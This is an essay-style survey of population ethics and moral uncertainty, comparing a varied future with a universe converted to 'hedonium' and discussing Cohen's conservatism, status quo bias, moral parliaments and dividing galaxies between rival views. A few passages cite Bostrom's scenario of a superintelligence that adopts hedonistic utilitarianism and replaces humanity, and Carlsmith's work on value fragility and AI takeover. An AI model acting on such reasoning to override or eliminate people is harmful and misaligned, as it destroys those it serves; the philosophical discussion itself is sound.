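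Regularly updating a robot's goal can also help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can give a person lasting improvements if the robot doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than the person can react. If the robot also leaves alone every attribute its current goal omits, then under some further assumptions the process leads to the best possible state. In practice, it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting things nobody has told it about. But the result shows that the earlier theorem about omitted attributes depends on giving the robot one incomplete goal and never changing it.

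Turner also points out that anything that steers the future could have slightly wrong values, so fragility isn't specific to AI. A human civilisation that never built a powerful AI could still forget about variety when spending its resources.

### Fragility between people

If small differences in values are so dangerous, other people may be as much of a threat as machines. In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines value fragility as the claim that if any two agents' values differ slightly, even after careful reflection, then a future intensely optimised for one agent's values will by default be low in value by the other's.

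The usual argument for the fragility of value is that slightly different values agree only in familiar cases. Among ordinary options, what scores well on one moral theory usually scores well on another, and almost every theory approves of giving to the poor. Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a route through the middle of a city and then go to opposite ends of the region. An agent that can rearrange whole galaxies has far more options, and the best one under one theory may be no better than a random arrangement of matter under another. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, agree about a great deal today. But given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would want as much bliss as possible, while negative utilitarians might be satisfied with an empty universe.

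Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss or with life in an experience machine. By Yudkowsky's standards, the future they would create would be worthless. Hedonists might even disagree with each other, if some believed that pleasure requires a sense of self and others believed that bare reward circuitry is enough. Each group would build its own kind of hedonium. The first group would think the second group's hedonium felt no pleasure and had no value, while the second would think the first group's minds felt pleasure but used more resources than necessary.

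Carlsmith takes the argument to an absurd conclusion, that you could trust only your present self with the universe, because even reading a book or falling in love might change your values slightly. He doesn't accept this, and he wouldn't be surprised if many other people, after reflection, would choose futures that are pretty great by his own standards. This is a guess, but if he is right, value isn't fragile to every small difference, and some differences between humans and AIs may be harmless too.

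He also describes values for which the claim seems to fail. An agent who wants *at least one* paperclip differs only slightly from one who wants as many as possible, but would leave nearly all the universe for other uses. An agent might also care somewhat about what others value. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering could be fairly content with paperclips, staples or bare rock. If neither a varied future nor a hedonium future contained any suffering, this person might not mind much which we chose.

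### The hedonist's loss and the pluralist's

A hedonist could also appeal to the fragility of value, though it is sometimes taken as a reason to prefer a rich and varied future to hedonium. Yudkowsky's story is about a mind without boredom. The hedonist could tell a story of the same form about a mind that knows pleasure is good and pain is bad, but also has a taste for novelty. This mind fills the galaxies with explorers, rival schools of painting and complicated friendships, using resources that could have produced a thousand times as much pleasure. For the hedonist, a single extra value has ruined the future.

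How much each side loses depends on the facts. Take the planner who could spend 100 units of resource on three types of life, yielding 10, 9 and 7.5 units of welfare each. Compare that with a case where hedonium yields a thousand times as much pleasure as any other kind of life, but is only one of a million types whose value has the same upper limit. Suppose there are enough resources to come close to the limit for all of them. Each side would then judge the other's favourite future as follows:

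| Case | Varied future, judged by total welfare | Uniform future, judged by a view that values variety |
|---|---|---|
| Three types with similar yields | 90% of the best possible | 61% of the best possible |
| A million types, with hedonium far more efficient | About 0.1% | At most 0.0001% |

The scores for the three types use the square-root formula from the earlier example. With three types, neither side would call the other's future worthless. With a million types and very efficient hedonium, each side thinks the other's future loses almost all the possible value. The hedonist sees a loss because the varied future produces pleasure much less efficiently, and the side that values variety sees one because a single type can contribute only a limited amount.

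The losses can also be small on both sides. Someone who values pleasure without limit, along with nine goods that need only one planet each, would devote nearly everything to hedonium. A hedonist would lose very little by giving up those nine planets.

The fragility of value gives us a reason to care a great deal about which values shape the future, but no reason to think that variety is one of the right ones. Yudkowsky's description of endless repetition as worthless has to rest on intuitions about repetition rather than on fragility. Someone who doesn't share those intuitions can accept every theorem about fragility and conclude that we should be very careful to build the right kind of hedonium.

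### A narrow target

Grace was not very worried by Yudkowsky's example of the endlessly repeated experience, because specifying something better didn't seem that hard to her. MacAskill responds in the follow-up post on his blog that if the Saturation View is even roughly right, the best future is a very narrow target, because even a future full of joyful and varied lives could leave out every alien and artificial kind of mind. If human-like experiences can cover only a millionth of the landscape, and every region's value has the same cap, then human joy and creativity can achieve at most a millionth of the available value.

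This problem differs from the one in Yudkowsky's stories, where a small omission destroys most of the future's value. If a planner who accepts the Saturation View forgets 1 per cent of the landscape, the future loses only about 1 per cent of its value. The target is still narrow because reaching it requires so many different things, and we would probably forget most of them without noticing.

A mistake about which experiences are alike could be much worse. Suppose a planner has the right formula but mistakenly treats every change of wallpaper as a new type of experience. As on Unification, she could give each copy of one efficient blissful mind a different background and score well by her own measure, although almost all the experiences would belong to one small region of the landscape. Similarly, Carlsmith points out that paperclips seem a bleak goal partly because they are repetitive, but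 that the digits of pi, which never repeat, would hardly be better. A planner who values variety needs the right distances between types as well as the right formula, and if she searches intensely for variety, she will exploit any mistake in those distances.

A future can miss most of the possible value without being bad. If the best possible future is a trillion times better than today's world, a future that achieves a millionth of its value is still a million times better than today's world. Grace's wondrous utopia could therefore be the same future as MacAskill's, which achieves only a tiny fraction of the possible value. Whether we call it a near-total loss depends on whether we compare it with the best possible future or with today's world.

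## Replacing what already exists

The arguments so far mostly compare finished futures, as if the planner could start with an empty universe. But Earth already contains people, animals, forests and cities, and a planner who wanted as much hedonium as possible would eventually use their matter too. You can object to that without caring about variety. Most of us would refuse to let the planner replace Earth even with an equally varied planet whose species, cultures and kinds of people were all different from ours and slightly better off.

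This objection doesn't apply to a cloud of gas in an empty galaxy, because turning it into hedonium would destroy nothing that most people value. Some environmental philosophers think we should leave even lifeless planets as they are. Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, doubt that preserving such planets could usually be worth more than turning them into something better. They think turning a dead planet into another Earth would clearly be good, and find it almost unthinkable that the reverse would be.

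*Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), by the mathematician Olle Häggström, quotes a passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* about how hedonium might replace us. If designers tell a superintelligence to do whatever is morally right, and it works out that hedonistic utilitarianism is true, it might turn the accessible universe into hedonium. Simulating existing human brains isn't the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so "a likely consequence is that we all die". Moving our minds onto computers beforehand wouldn't save us, because the same hardware could produce more pleasure by running something else.

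### The world destruction argument

Negative utilitarians want only to minimise suffering. R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that their theory would require them to destroy the world, since painlessly ending all life would end all suffering. Many philosophers who make this argument prefer traditional utilitarianism, which also counts happiness. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that traditional utilitarianism can also require killing everyone, if happier beings would take our place.

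Suppose someone has these options, which lead to different amounts of future happiness and suffering:

| Option | Happiness | Suffering | Traditional score | Negative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone alive | 100 | 40 | 60 | −40 |
| Kill everyone painlessly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill everyone and create new beings | 300 | 100 | 200 | −100 |

Traditional utilitarianism implies that one should kill everyone and create the new beings, even though this more than doubles the suffering, while negative utilitarianism implies that one should kill everyone without creating the new beings. In another of Knutsson's cases, the world is already a paradise without suffering, and traditional utilitarianism still implies that it would be right to kill everyone there for slightly higher total well-being.

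Giving up hedonism doesn't avoid the problem. Knutsson points out that a pluralist who values beauty as well as welfare could be obliged to replace our world with a happier and more beautiful one. Similarly, on the Saturation View, a world that used our matter for many stranger kinds of joy could be better than one that kept us.

Some utilitarians would welcome being replaced. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö hopes that wiser and happier beings will succeed us, beginning with genetically improved people and ending with blissful robots spread across the stars. He may mean a gradual and peaceful change. Knutsson answers that a negative utilitarian can give an equally vivid description of the horrors that an empty world would prevent. He also thinks that killing to prevent harm is easier to justify than killing to create happiness. We put down injured animals to end their pain, and a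 police officer may shoot someone who is about to kill others, but few of us would kill anyone to make room for somebody happier.

Another reply is that killing everyone is very unlikely to have the best results in practice. The attempt might fail and leave things much worse, and utilitarians have good reasons to cooperate with people whose values differ from theirs. Negative utilitarians can give much the same reply. The reply is weakest in the case of hedonium, because a superintelligence might be able to replace us with little risk of failure.

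Utilitarians can also argue that people usually do more good if they are firmly disposed not to kill. But this doesn't change which act would be right, and Knutsson thinks utilitarians ought to calculate the consequences when the stakes are so enormous.

He claims only that the two theories are about equally vulnerable. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* notes that Johan Gustafsson accepts that many common objections to negative utilitarianism have counterparts against classical utilitarianism. Anyone who rejects negative utilitarianism because it permits destroying the world therefore has to explain why replacing the world would be more acceptable.

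Someone who accepts the total view only as a theory of value can still say that killing everyone would be wrong, for instance because people have rights. But rights rule out only some ways of replacing what exists. Suppose everyone now alive lives a long life and nobody chooses to have children. After the last person dies, the planner turns Earth, with its forests, cities and libraries, into hedonium. The planner has violated no human being's rights, but many people would still think something valuable had been lost.

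### Cohen's conservatism

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) tries to explain this kind of loss. He defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when we could replace it with something more valuable. He thinks that if we care only about the amount of value in the world, we treat valuable things as containers that we can swap for fuller ones.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, imagine that Michelangelo carved *David* from a unique material and could destroy it to carve an even more beautiful *Eve*. On Cohen's view, we should value *David* as the particular statue it is, which gives us a reason to keep it. We can also value something because of its relation to us, as a bride values her own wedding dress more than a finer one. Cohen thinks both kinds of reason apply to human beings, because we are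 valuable creatures of a particular kind and because we are *us*. He wouldn't even want to remove all our bad traits, partly because they belong to the package we cherish.

These reasons can lose to others. Bader (2013), in a review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, gives the condition for replacing something as

y − x > Δ(x)

where x is the value of the existing thing, y is the value of its replacement, and Δ(x) is the size of the bias. If Earth is worth 100 and the bias is 20, we should refuse a replacement worth 115 and accept one worth 130, while regretting what we lose. A bias of this size wouldn't save Earth if hedonium were a thousand times better. A conservative would have to argue that hedonium isn't nearly that valuable, or that the reason to keep Earth is far stronger than the reason to keep a statue.

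Bader doubts that we should treat the bias as extra value. The replacement will also exist once we have made it, so it will then have an extra 20 too. If we count this in advance, the two biases cancel out and we should accept the replacement worth 115. If we don't, we should dread the change beforehand, because we would lose 120 and gain only 115. Afterwards we should be glad of it, because the replacement would then be worth 135. He finds it more promising to say that existing things have a status we ought to respect. The reason to keep Earth would then be more like the reason not to kill someone, and it might hold even against a very large gain.

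Other philosophers have tried to explain the same judgements without Cohen's principle. Suppose Michelangelo has just finished *Eve* when he thinks of a better statue he could make from the same material. Pugh and colleagues find it much less objectionable to destroy *Eve* then than to destroy *David*, which people have admired for centuries, and they suggest that history explains much of the difference. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that consequentialists can explain many such cases by treating historical significance as valuable for its own sake. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, appeals instead to the pain of losing things we are attached to. This explains the wedding dress case well, but it is less helpful as an objection to replacing everyone with hedonium, because if everyone died painlessly at the same moment,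 nobody would remain to feel the loss.

*Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) argues that Cohen's own examples don't support his principle over ordinary theories of value. It offers a different example that does support his principle, at least for people who share his attitude. So someone can want to keep Earth without being a conservative in Cohen's sense.

### Status quo bias

Perhaps we want to keep Earth only because we are used to it. The same bias may have affected people's answers about the experience machine, and it can be strong. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those who had reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Of the customers with the less reliable service,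 58.3 per cent also chose to keep what they had.

Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. If someone thinks increasing human intelligence would be bad, we should ask whether they think decreasing it would be good. If they oppose both changes, they need to explain why the present level is better than one slightly higher or lower. There may be a good explanation, such as the disruption a change would cause. If they can't find one, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

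The reversal test is for quantities that can go up or down, so it doesn't fit the choice between Earth and hedonium very well. *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016) argues that it is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord thought. A similar test is to ask someone what she would create in empty space. If she would choose a varied world there too, her preference doesn't depend on what already exists. If she would choose hedonium in empty space but refuse to turn Earth into it, we still need to know whether she has a good reason for treating Earth differently.

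Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, defines status quo bias as a tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, and argues that this is not always irrational. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan destroy Job's family and later gives Job ten more children. Job still has reason to wish he had kept the family he lost, however good the new children are. Someone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence can give a similar answer to the Reversal Test, which challenges such people to explain why the current level is best. If Cohen is right that we have reason to keep valuable things even when we could replace them with better ones, they can reply that either change might damage a valuable way of life that exists now.

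Cohen's principle doesn't justify every preference for what we have. Nebel imagines a genie who could switch British traffic to the right-hand side of the road without costs or accidents. Driving on the left isn't valuable in itself, so the principle gives no reason to refuse. It gives no reason to preserve injustice or suffering either. Knutsson cites two experts who rated the lives of caged laying hens at −8 and −7 on a scale from −10 to 10, and a conservative in Cohen's sense should be happy to see such lives disappear. Nebel also warns that people may use the principle to rationalise keeping whatever is familiar.

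Conservatives can accept much improvement. Pugh and colleagues use Cohen's example of All Souls College in Oxford, which has installed plumbing and electricity and is still recognisably All Souls. Turning its chapel into a gym would threaten its identity. Pearce's gradients of bliss might count as an improvement by this standard, because people would keep their memories. Reducing each of us to bare reward circuitry would surely replace us, even if the change took a thousand years.

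### Future beings and existing hedonium

As Bader explains, Cohen's principle covers both what exists today and anything else that will exist whatever we choose, such as a future forest that will grow in any case. It doesn't cover beings who will exist only if we decide to create them, so it gives the planner no reason to create either a trillion blissful minds or a trillion painters and divers.

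That doesn't affect much of the dispute about the best future. Suppose something is bound to replace humanity, and the planner can decide only whether it will be hedonium or a varied civilisation. Neither exists yet, and each will exist only if the planner chooses it, so conservatism doesn't favour either.

Once hedonium existed, conservatism would protect it too, provided it was valuable. Suppose again that Earth is worth 100 and that there is a bias of 20 towards keeping whatever already exists, so keeping Earth counts as 120. The planner should not replace Earth with hedonium worth 115, but may replace it with a varied civilisation worth 130. If the planner makes the hedonium anyway, keeping it counts as 135. It would then be wrong to replace the hedonium with the varied civilisation, even though the varied civilisation was the right choice at the start.

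Baum and Owe expect a similar problem if a civilisation fills the space around it with whatever it considers best and later discovers something better. They suggest the civilisation could leave the first region alone and use the new design further out.

If history matters as much as Pugh and colleagues think, there would be less reason to preserve hedonium made yesterday than an old civilisation, just as there is less reason to preserve the new *Eve* than *David*. But hedonium could last for billions of years and acquire a history. Each blissful mind would also be a particular thing, even if it had a trillion duplicates, so a conservative would have some reason not to destroy one to make another exactly like it.

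The same goes for MacAskill's two worlds. If Homogeneity already existed, a conservative would have a reason to protect its inhabitants from a planner who wanted to replace them with those of Variety. Cohen's view supports keeping the particular people, species and places that exist, which on Earth happen to be varied. Someone who accepts this view could leave Earth as it is and fill every empty galaxy with hedonium.

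## Choosing under moral uncertainty

Someone could follow every argument so far and still not know whether a varied future is better than a uniform one. This is *moral uncertainty*, and it would remain even if they knew exactly what each choice would produce. If they control resources, they may have to act anyway. We may already hedge against moral uncertainty without noticing when we prefer Variety to Homogeneity. A planner can also hedge on purpose, but philosophers disagree about how.

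Suppose the planner gives 40 per cent credence to the hedonist view, that hedonium is best, and 60 per cent to the variety view, that a varied future is best. She has to divide a fixed stock of resources, with a share x going to a varied future and the rest to hedonium. Assume for now that the result scores 1 − x on the hedonist view and x on the variety view, so that both are linear in resources. These scores ignore any pleasure in the varied future and any value the variety view gives to hedonium, to keep the arithmetic simple.

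### Following the likeliest theory

The simplest method, which philosophers call *My Favourite Theory*, is to act on whichever theory seems most likely to be true. Following it here means devoting all resources to the varied future.

The answer depends on how we count theories. Suppose the planner's 60 per cent is really 30 per cent for a view on which varied lives matter and 30 per cent for one on which varied experiences matter. Hedonism is now her favourite theory, so she devotes everything to hedonium, even though she is no more confident in hedonism than before. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) discusses choosing the option most likely to be permissible instead. That rule would favour the varied future again, provided both variety views recommend the same one.

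Neither method accounts for how much is at stake. Both select an option that is only slightly better under the most likely theory, even if it is catastrophic under the rival theory.

### Maximising expected moral value

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that when theories are comparable, we should treat moral uncertainty much like uncertainty about the weather. For each option, we multiply the value it has on each theory by our credence in that theory, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total. For the planner, this is

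0.4(1 − x) + 0.6x = 0.4 + 0.2x

The total is highest when x is 1, so she should again give everything to the varied future. That has an expected value of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for an equal split and 0.4 for all hedonium. So being unsure doesn't by itself give her a reason to mix. If her credence in hedonism rose from 49 to 51 per cent, she should switch the entire universe from variety to hedonium.

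Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe a donor called James who can't decide whether relieving poverty or helping animals does more good per pound. People in his position are often strongly inclined to split the money, but maximising expected value favours a split only if returns diminish on at least one of the moral theories they are considering.

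Returns do diminish on a view like the Saturation View, which puts an upper limit on value. Suppose the varied future now scores

x / (x + 0.01)

One per cent of the resources is enough for half the possible value, and further resources add less and less. The hedonist view stays linear, and the best possible future still scores about 1 on each theory. The planner should keep moving resources to the varied future until the expected gain on one theory equals the expected loss on the other:

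0.6 × 0.01 / (x + 0.01)² = 0.4

This gives x = 0.112, or about 11 per cent.

| Share for the varied future | Hedonist score | Variety score | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 11% | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.99 | 0.59 |

The planner thinks the variety view is more likely to be true, but she should still devote almost nine tenths of her resources to hedonium. Increasing the varied future's share from 11 to 100 per cent would raise the variety score only from 0.92 to 0.99, while the hedonist score would fall from 0.89 to zero. My Favourite Theory implies that she should make this change.

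Her exact credences matter much less than in the linear case. The best share for the varied future would be 4 per cent if she were 80 per cent confident in hedonism, and 19 per cent if she were 20 per cent confident.

### Bargaining between theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explore a method that would let James split his money even if both theories are linear. They imagine representatives of the two theories bargaining. The *disagreement point* is the result if the representatives fail to agree. For each option, the method raises each theory's gain over that point to the power of James's credence in the theory, then multiplies the results. It chooses the option with the largest product.

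If both sides would get nothing from disagreement, the planner with two linear theories should maximise

(1 − x)^0.4 × x^0.6

which is largest when x is 0.6. She should give 60 per cent to the varied future and 40 per cent to hedonium, matching her credences. In the case with diminishing returns, bargaining gives the varied future about 11 per cent, almost exactly what expected value does.

Bargaining also doesn't require comparing how much is at stake on different theories. Multiplying every hedonist score by a million multiplies every product by a million, so the best split stays the same.

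The disagreement point is hard to choose because there is no real negotiation that could break down. Setting it at zero for both sides makes sense if the resources would otherwise go unused. But if they would all become hedonium by default, giving the varied future any share would leave the hedonist side worse off than disagreement, so the varied future would get nothing.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object to the kind of caution behind the 60/40 split. In the linear case, their method treats dividing the resources as no better or worse than a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of an entirely varied future and a 40 per cent chance of nothing but hedonium, because each theory's expected score is the same either way. Most people who want to split would be less happy with the lottery, so the method doesn't seem to capture their reason for splitting. Diminishing returns can explain a preference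 for splitting, since the lottery then has expected scores of 0.40 and 0.59, while the 11 per cent split scores 0.89 and 0.92.

Another problem is that the result can depend on whether we bargain over decisions separately or together. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny must choose between killing one person and letting two die, and also between giving money to local homeless people and using it to reduce the risk of extinction. She divides her credence equally between common-sense morality, on which the first choice matters much more, and utilitarianism, on which the second does. If she bargains over each choice separately, she should toss a coin for each. If she bargains over both together, she should let the two die and use the money to reduce extinction risk, which follows each theory on the choice it treats as more important. The planner would face the same problem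 if she could bargain over each galaxy separately or over all of them together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that at least one version of maximising expected value is better than bargaining.

Other writers start by dividing resources rather than multiplying scores. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers a donor who gives 60 per cent of her donations to the cause favoured by a theory in which she has 60 per cent credence. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores giving each theory's imaginary agent a share of your resources in proportion to your credence in it, then letting the agents bargain. With diminishing returns, the planner's initial 60/40 division has an expected value of only 0.75. The agent for variety could give up most of its share and lose little, but it would want something in return, and the hedonist agent has nothing to offer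 in this single choice.

### A moral parliament

Newberry and Ord develop an idea of Nick Bostrom's in which each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to the planner's credence in it. Here hedonism has 40 delegates and the variety view has 60. Under ordinary majority voting, the 60 could ignore the 40. So the delegates negotiate and vote believing that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. The planner actually adopts the option with the most votes. The supposed lottery gives both sides a reason to compromise, and not holding it avoids the risk that an option almost nobody supports will win.

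This works well with diminishing returns. If nobody compromised, the delegates would expect scores of 0.40 for hedonism and 0.59 for variety. Any split that gives the varied future between about 1.5 and 60 per cent is better for both sides. The rules don't determine where in that range the delegates would settle, and Newberry and Ord acknowledge that they haven't fully specified the method.

In the linear case, the delegates have nothing to gain from compromise, because no split gives both sides more than the lottery would. If each delegate votes for their favourite future, the varied future gets the most votes, and the planner gives it everything. The parliament then leads to the same choice as My Favourite Theory.

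A parliament can also give inconsistent advice. Suppose the planner divides her credence equally among three theories, which rank hedonium (H), a varied future (V) and copies of an improved Earth (E) in these orders:

- H, V, E
- V, E, H
- E, H, V

Two thirds of the delegates prefer H to V, two thirds prefer V to E, and two thirds prefer E to H. So whichever future she chooses, most of the delegates would prefer another.

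### Comparing the stakes

The expected values above assume that a universe of hedonium is about as good on the hedonist view as a fully varied universe is on the variety view. Neither theory implies this, because we can multiply all of a theory's values by the same positive number without changing what it recommends, just as we can rescale the strengths of a mind's desires without changing what it chooses.

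In the linear case, the planner should switch everything to hedonium if the hedonist stakes are more than 1.5 times as large as the variety stakes. With diminishing returns, her best split depends on how we make the two scales match:

| What we make equal on the two theories | Share for the varied future |
|---|---|
| The value of the first small amount of resources put to the use each theory favours | 0.2% |
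| The difference between the best and worst splits | 11% |
| The variance of the scores across all possible splits | 21% |
| The value of the last small amount of resources put to the use each theory favours | 100% |

The first row suits someone who agrees with the hedonist about the value of a new kind of joy but thinks near-copies are worth less. MacAskill designed the Saturation View to agree with the total view about small populations, which fits this row. The last row suits someone who agrees with the hedonist about the value of yet another copy but thinks hedonists undervalue new kinds of joy. These two people could rank every possible future the same way, yet they should give the planner almost opposite advice.

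MacAskill and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in views about animals. Someone who comes to believe that human and animal welfare matter equally might think animals matter far more than people usually assume, or that humans matter far less. They treat these as different theories and think it reasonable to give each some credence. But the version with larger stakes can then largely determine the decision. If the planner's 40 per cent credence in hedonism consists of 39 per cent for the version with ordinary stakes and 1 per cent for a version with stakes a thousand times larger, the best share for the varied future drops from 11 to 1.4 per cent.

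With large enough stakes, a theory can dominate even if the planner barely believes it. If the hedonist stakes are a million times larger, she should turn everything into hedonium even if she is 99.9 per cent sure of the variety view. This is fanaticism again, but about moral theories instead of gambles. An upper limit on value within the variety view doesn't prevent it, because the enormous stakes come from hedonism.

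### For and against normalising

*Normalising* theories means putting them on a common scale by making some feature of them equal, such as their range or variance. The main argument for this is that theories we have equal credence in should have equal influence, or "equal say".

Lockhart's version gives every theory the same range, so that the best option is equally good on every theory and the worst is equally bad. MacAskill and colleagues argue that this doesn't give theories equal say. Suppose Sophie has 1 per cent credence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong, and 99 per cent credence in a form of utilitarianism on which nothing can be worse than forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. If both theories have the same range, lying is as bad on the first as causing all that agony is on the second. Lockhart's version therefore implies that she should refuse to lie to a murderer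 at the door, even to save her family.

They prefer to give each theory's scores the same variance. A theory that rates all options equally has no influence on the decision, so they measure a theory's influence by how far its scores are from being all the same. That distance is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

In the planner's case, nearly all splits score close to 1 on the variety view, so equalising variance stretches that view's scores and helps the varied future. The result depends on which options we include and how we weight them. *No Easy Eutopia* considers futures ranging from the worst feasible to the best, where equalising variance instead gives larger stakes to the view without an upper limit.

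Fairness is an odd reason to normalise theories, since theories can't be treated unfairly. If little is at stake according to a theory, we should represent it that way. MacAskill and colleagues agree, and recommend equal variance only when there is no fact about how the theories compare. It is disputable whether this is true of hedonism and the variety view. Both views seem to assign the same value to a single happy life in an otherwise empty universe, which is a reason to compare them directly, as in the table's first row. But MacAskill and colleagues point out that if total and average utilitarianism are matched on a world with one person, the total view would determine the answer to almost every real question about population. Matching them on an enormous population would favour the average view just as heavily.

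*No Easy Eutopia* raises a further objection to normalising by the best and worst outcomes. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than people had thought. Suppose we set the value of the best feasible future at 1 on every theory. Then, when choosing between options of a known size, we should have responded to this discovery by giving any theory with no upper limit on value less than a billionth of the weight we gave it before.

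The same thing would happen to the planner if she discovered that she had ten times the resources. If she kept her existing scales, she would devote the same amount to variety and turn all the new resources into hedonium. If she instead reset the value of the best future to 1 on both theories, she would more than triple the amount she devoted to variety, although neither theory had become more plausible. This is a strong reason not to fix the scale by how much we happen to be able to do.

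Bargaining and the parliament avoid these comparisons, but they still have drawbacks. Newberry and Ord cite a result by the philosopher Nick Beckstead that any way of handling uncertainty must be reckless about tiny chances of enormous value, be too timid about them, or rank options inconsistently. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also leave open whether fanaticism is a mistake.

The figure of 11 per cent therefore depends on the scales used to compare the stakes. If the hedonist stakes are ten times larger, the varied future should get about 3 per cent, and if the variety stakes are ten times larger, it should get about 38 per cent. If the planner thinks the stakes differ by no more than that, she should create both kinds of future. If she has no idea how they compare, expected value gives her little guidance.

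### Splitting now or waiting

The planner could also postpone the decision and try to find out which theory is true. She could then revise her credences before acting, whereas splitting now means betting on both theories with the credences she already has.

MacAskill and colleagues measure the value of moral information by how much it should improve our decisions. In the linear case, the planner's best choice now has an expected value of 0.6. If she could learn for certain which theory is true, she would always choose the best future, for an expected value of 1, so she should be willing to give up as much as 40 per cent of her resources for the answer. With diminishing returns, she can already get 0.91 by splitting, and certainty would raise this only to 0.99. Settling the question is then less urgent, and the answer is worth at most about 22 per cent of her resources.

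Moral inquiry rarely gives us certainty. In one of their examples, a philanthropist with $10 million is 99 per cent sure that improving the lives of farmed hens has no value, but if she is wrong, helping hens would do 38 times as much good as her preferred grant for malaria nets. She should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million to know for certain, and up to $2.3 million for an investigation that is right 90 per cent of the time. She should pay nothing for one that is right 70 per cent of the time, since she would fund the nets whatever the result. Similarly, the planner with two linear theories would gain nothing from an investigation that is right only 60 per cent of the time.

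Forethought argues that committing now to a particular vision of the best future would be a great mistake, because we should hope to make much more moral progress. MacAskill suggests aiming instead for *viatopia*, a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. In viatopia, many futures would remain possible, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions through careful reflection.

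Waiting is risky, however, because the planner might lose control of the resources. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that this happens before she learns the answer, and that whatever she hasn't used is then wasted. With diminishing returns, her options compare like this:

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Use everything now, with 11% for the varied future | 0.91 |
| Wait with everything | 0.89 |
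| Create a varied future with 3% now and wait with the rest | 0.93 |

The third plan is best because a small varied civilisation secures three quarters of the possible value on the variety view and leaves nearly all the resources available for whichever theory proves right. Starting with a little hedonium would secure much less, since 3 per cent of the resources gives only 3 per cent of the value on the hedonist view. If the risk of losing control were only 1 per cent, the planner should still create the varied civilisation now, but with about 0.2 per cent of the resources.

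This plan assumes that the small civilisation won't limit later choices. If its members spread, or gain a claim to the remaining resources, creating them would determine the use of more than 3 per cent of the total. Hedonium might be easier to contain, since simple blissful minds would have no plans of their own, but it could be wrong to dismantle it even after deciding that creating it was a mistake.

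Delay can also unintentionally favour one side. The people who reflect on the question might hold on to early twenty-first-century values, or their values might drift until they no longer track anything worthwhile. *No Easy Eutopia* also warns that a society too anxious about moral error could stifle the freedom and openness that moral progress needs.

Other people may act while the planner deliberates. The first wave of space settlement could claim essentially all the resources we can ever reach. If whoever arrives first keeps what they find, a few people could own most of the galaxies before she decides. To keep the choice open, she would have to support some early limits on settlement, even though those limits would themselves favour some futures over others.

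## Dividing the cosmos between rival views

A planner who can't choose between hedonism and the variety view can split her resources between them. When different people hold the two views, each side may be certain that it is right, and they need a split that both will accept. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom suggests keeping the Milky Way for humans, other animals and whatever they might develop into, and letting a superintelligence turn every other galaxy it can reach into hedonium.

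Bostrom thought this would leave about a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, gives a lower figure of about 20 billion, containing at least 10²¹ stars, because the expansion of space puts 95 per cent of the galaxies we can now see permanently out of reach. The Milky Way has at most about 10¹² stars, so the preserve would take no more than a billionth of the total. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, estimates that each year of delay loses about one part in five billion of what we could reach. The hedonists would therefore lose no more by giving up the Milky Way than by waiting five years, and a century of negotiation would lose them only one part in 50 million.

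In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, Olle Häggström objects that these fractions are irrelevant. The other galaxies are the same with or without the preserve, so we should compare only what happens inside it. Similarly, we wouldn't excuse a murder because seven billion other people were still alive. The choice might be between 10²⁴ beings thriving in the Milky Way and 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. Häggström would prefer to keep the preserve too, but he doubts that anyone who puts great weight on morality can consistently do so if hedonism is true.

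This is a good objection to a hedonist who already controls everything, since she gains nothing by giving up a galaxy. But a hedonist with rivals might lose the whole universe. If insisting on the Milky Way raised the chance of that by more than one in a billion, she would do better by her own theory to give it up.

What the other side gets from the preserve depends on why they object to hedonium. People who want to keep Earth get nearly everything they want, whereas people who want the *universe* to be varied may get almost nothing. Suppose they accept the curve from the last section, on which 1 per cent of all resources produces half the possible value:

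| Galaxies for the varied future | Hedonist score | Variety score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 1 | 0.000000005 |
| 200 million (1%) | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 2 billion (10%) | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 10 billion (50%) | 0.50 | 0.98 |

They should ask for far more than the Milky Way, but the two sides can still reach a deal that gives each about 90 per cent of what it wants.

### Preserving Earth, and sharing with digital minds

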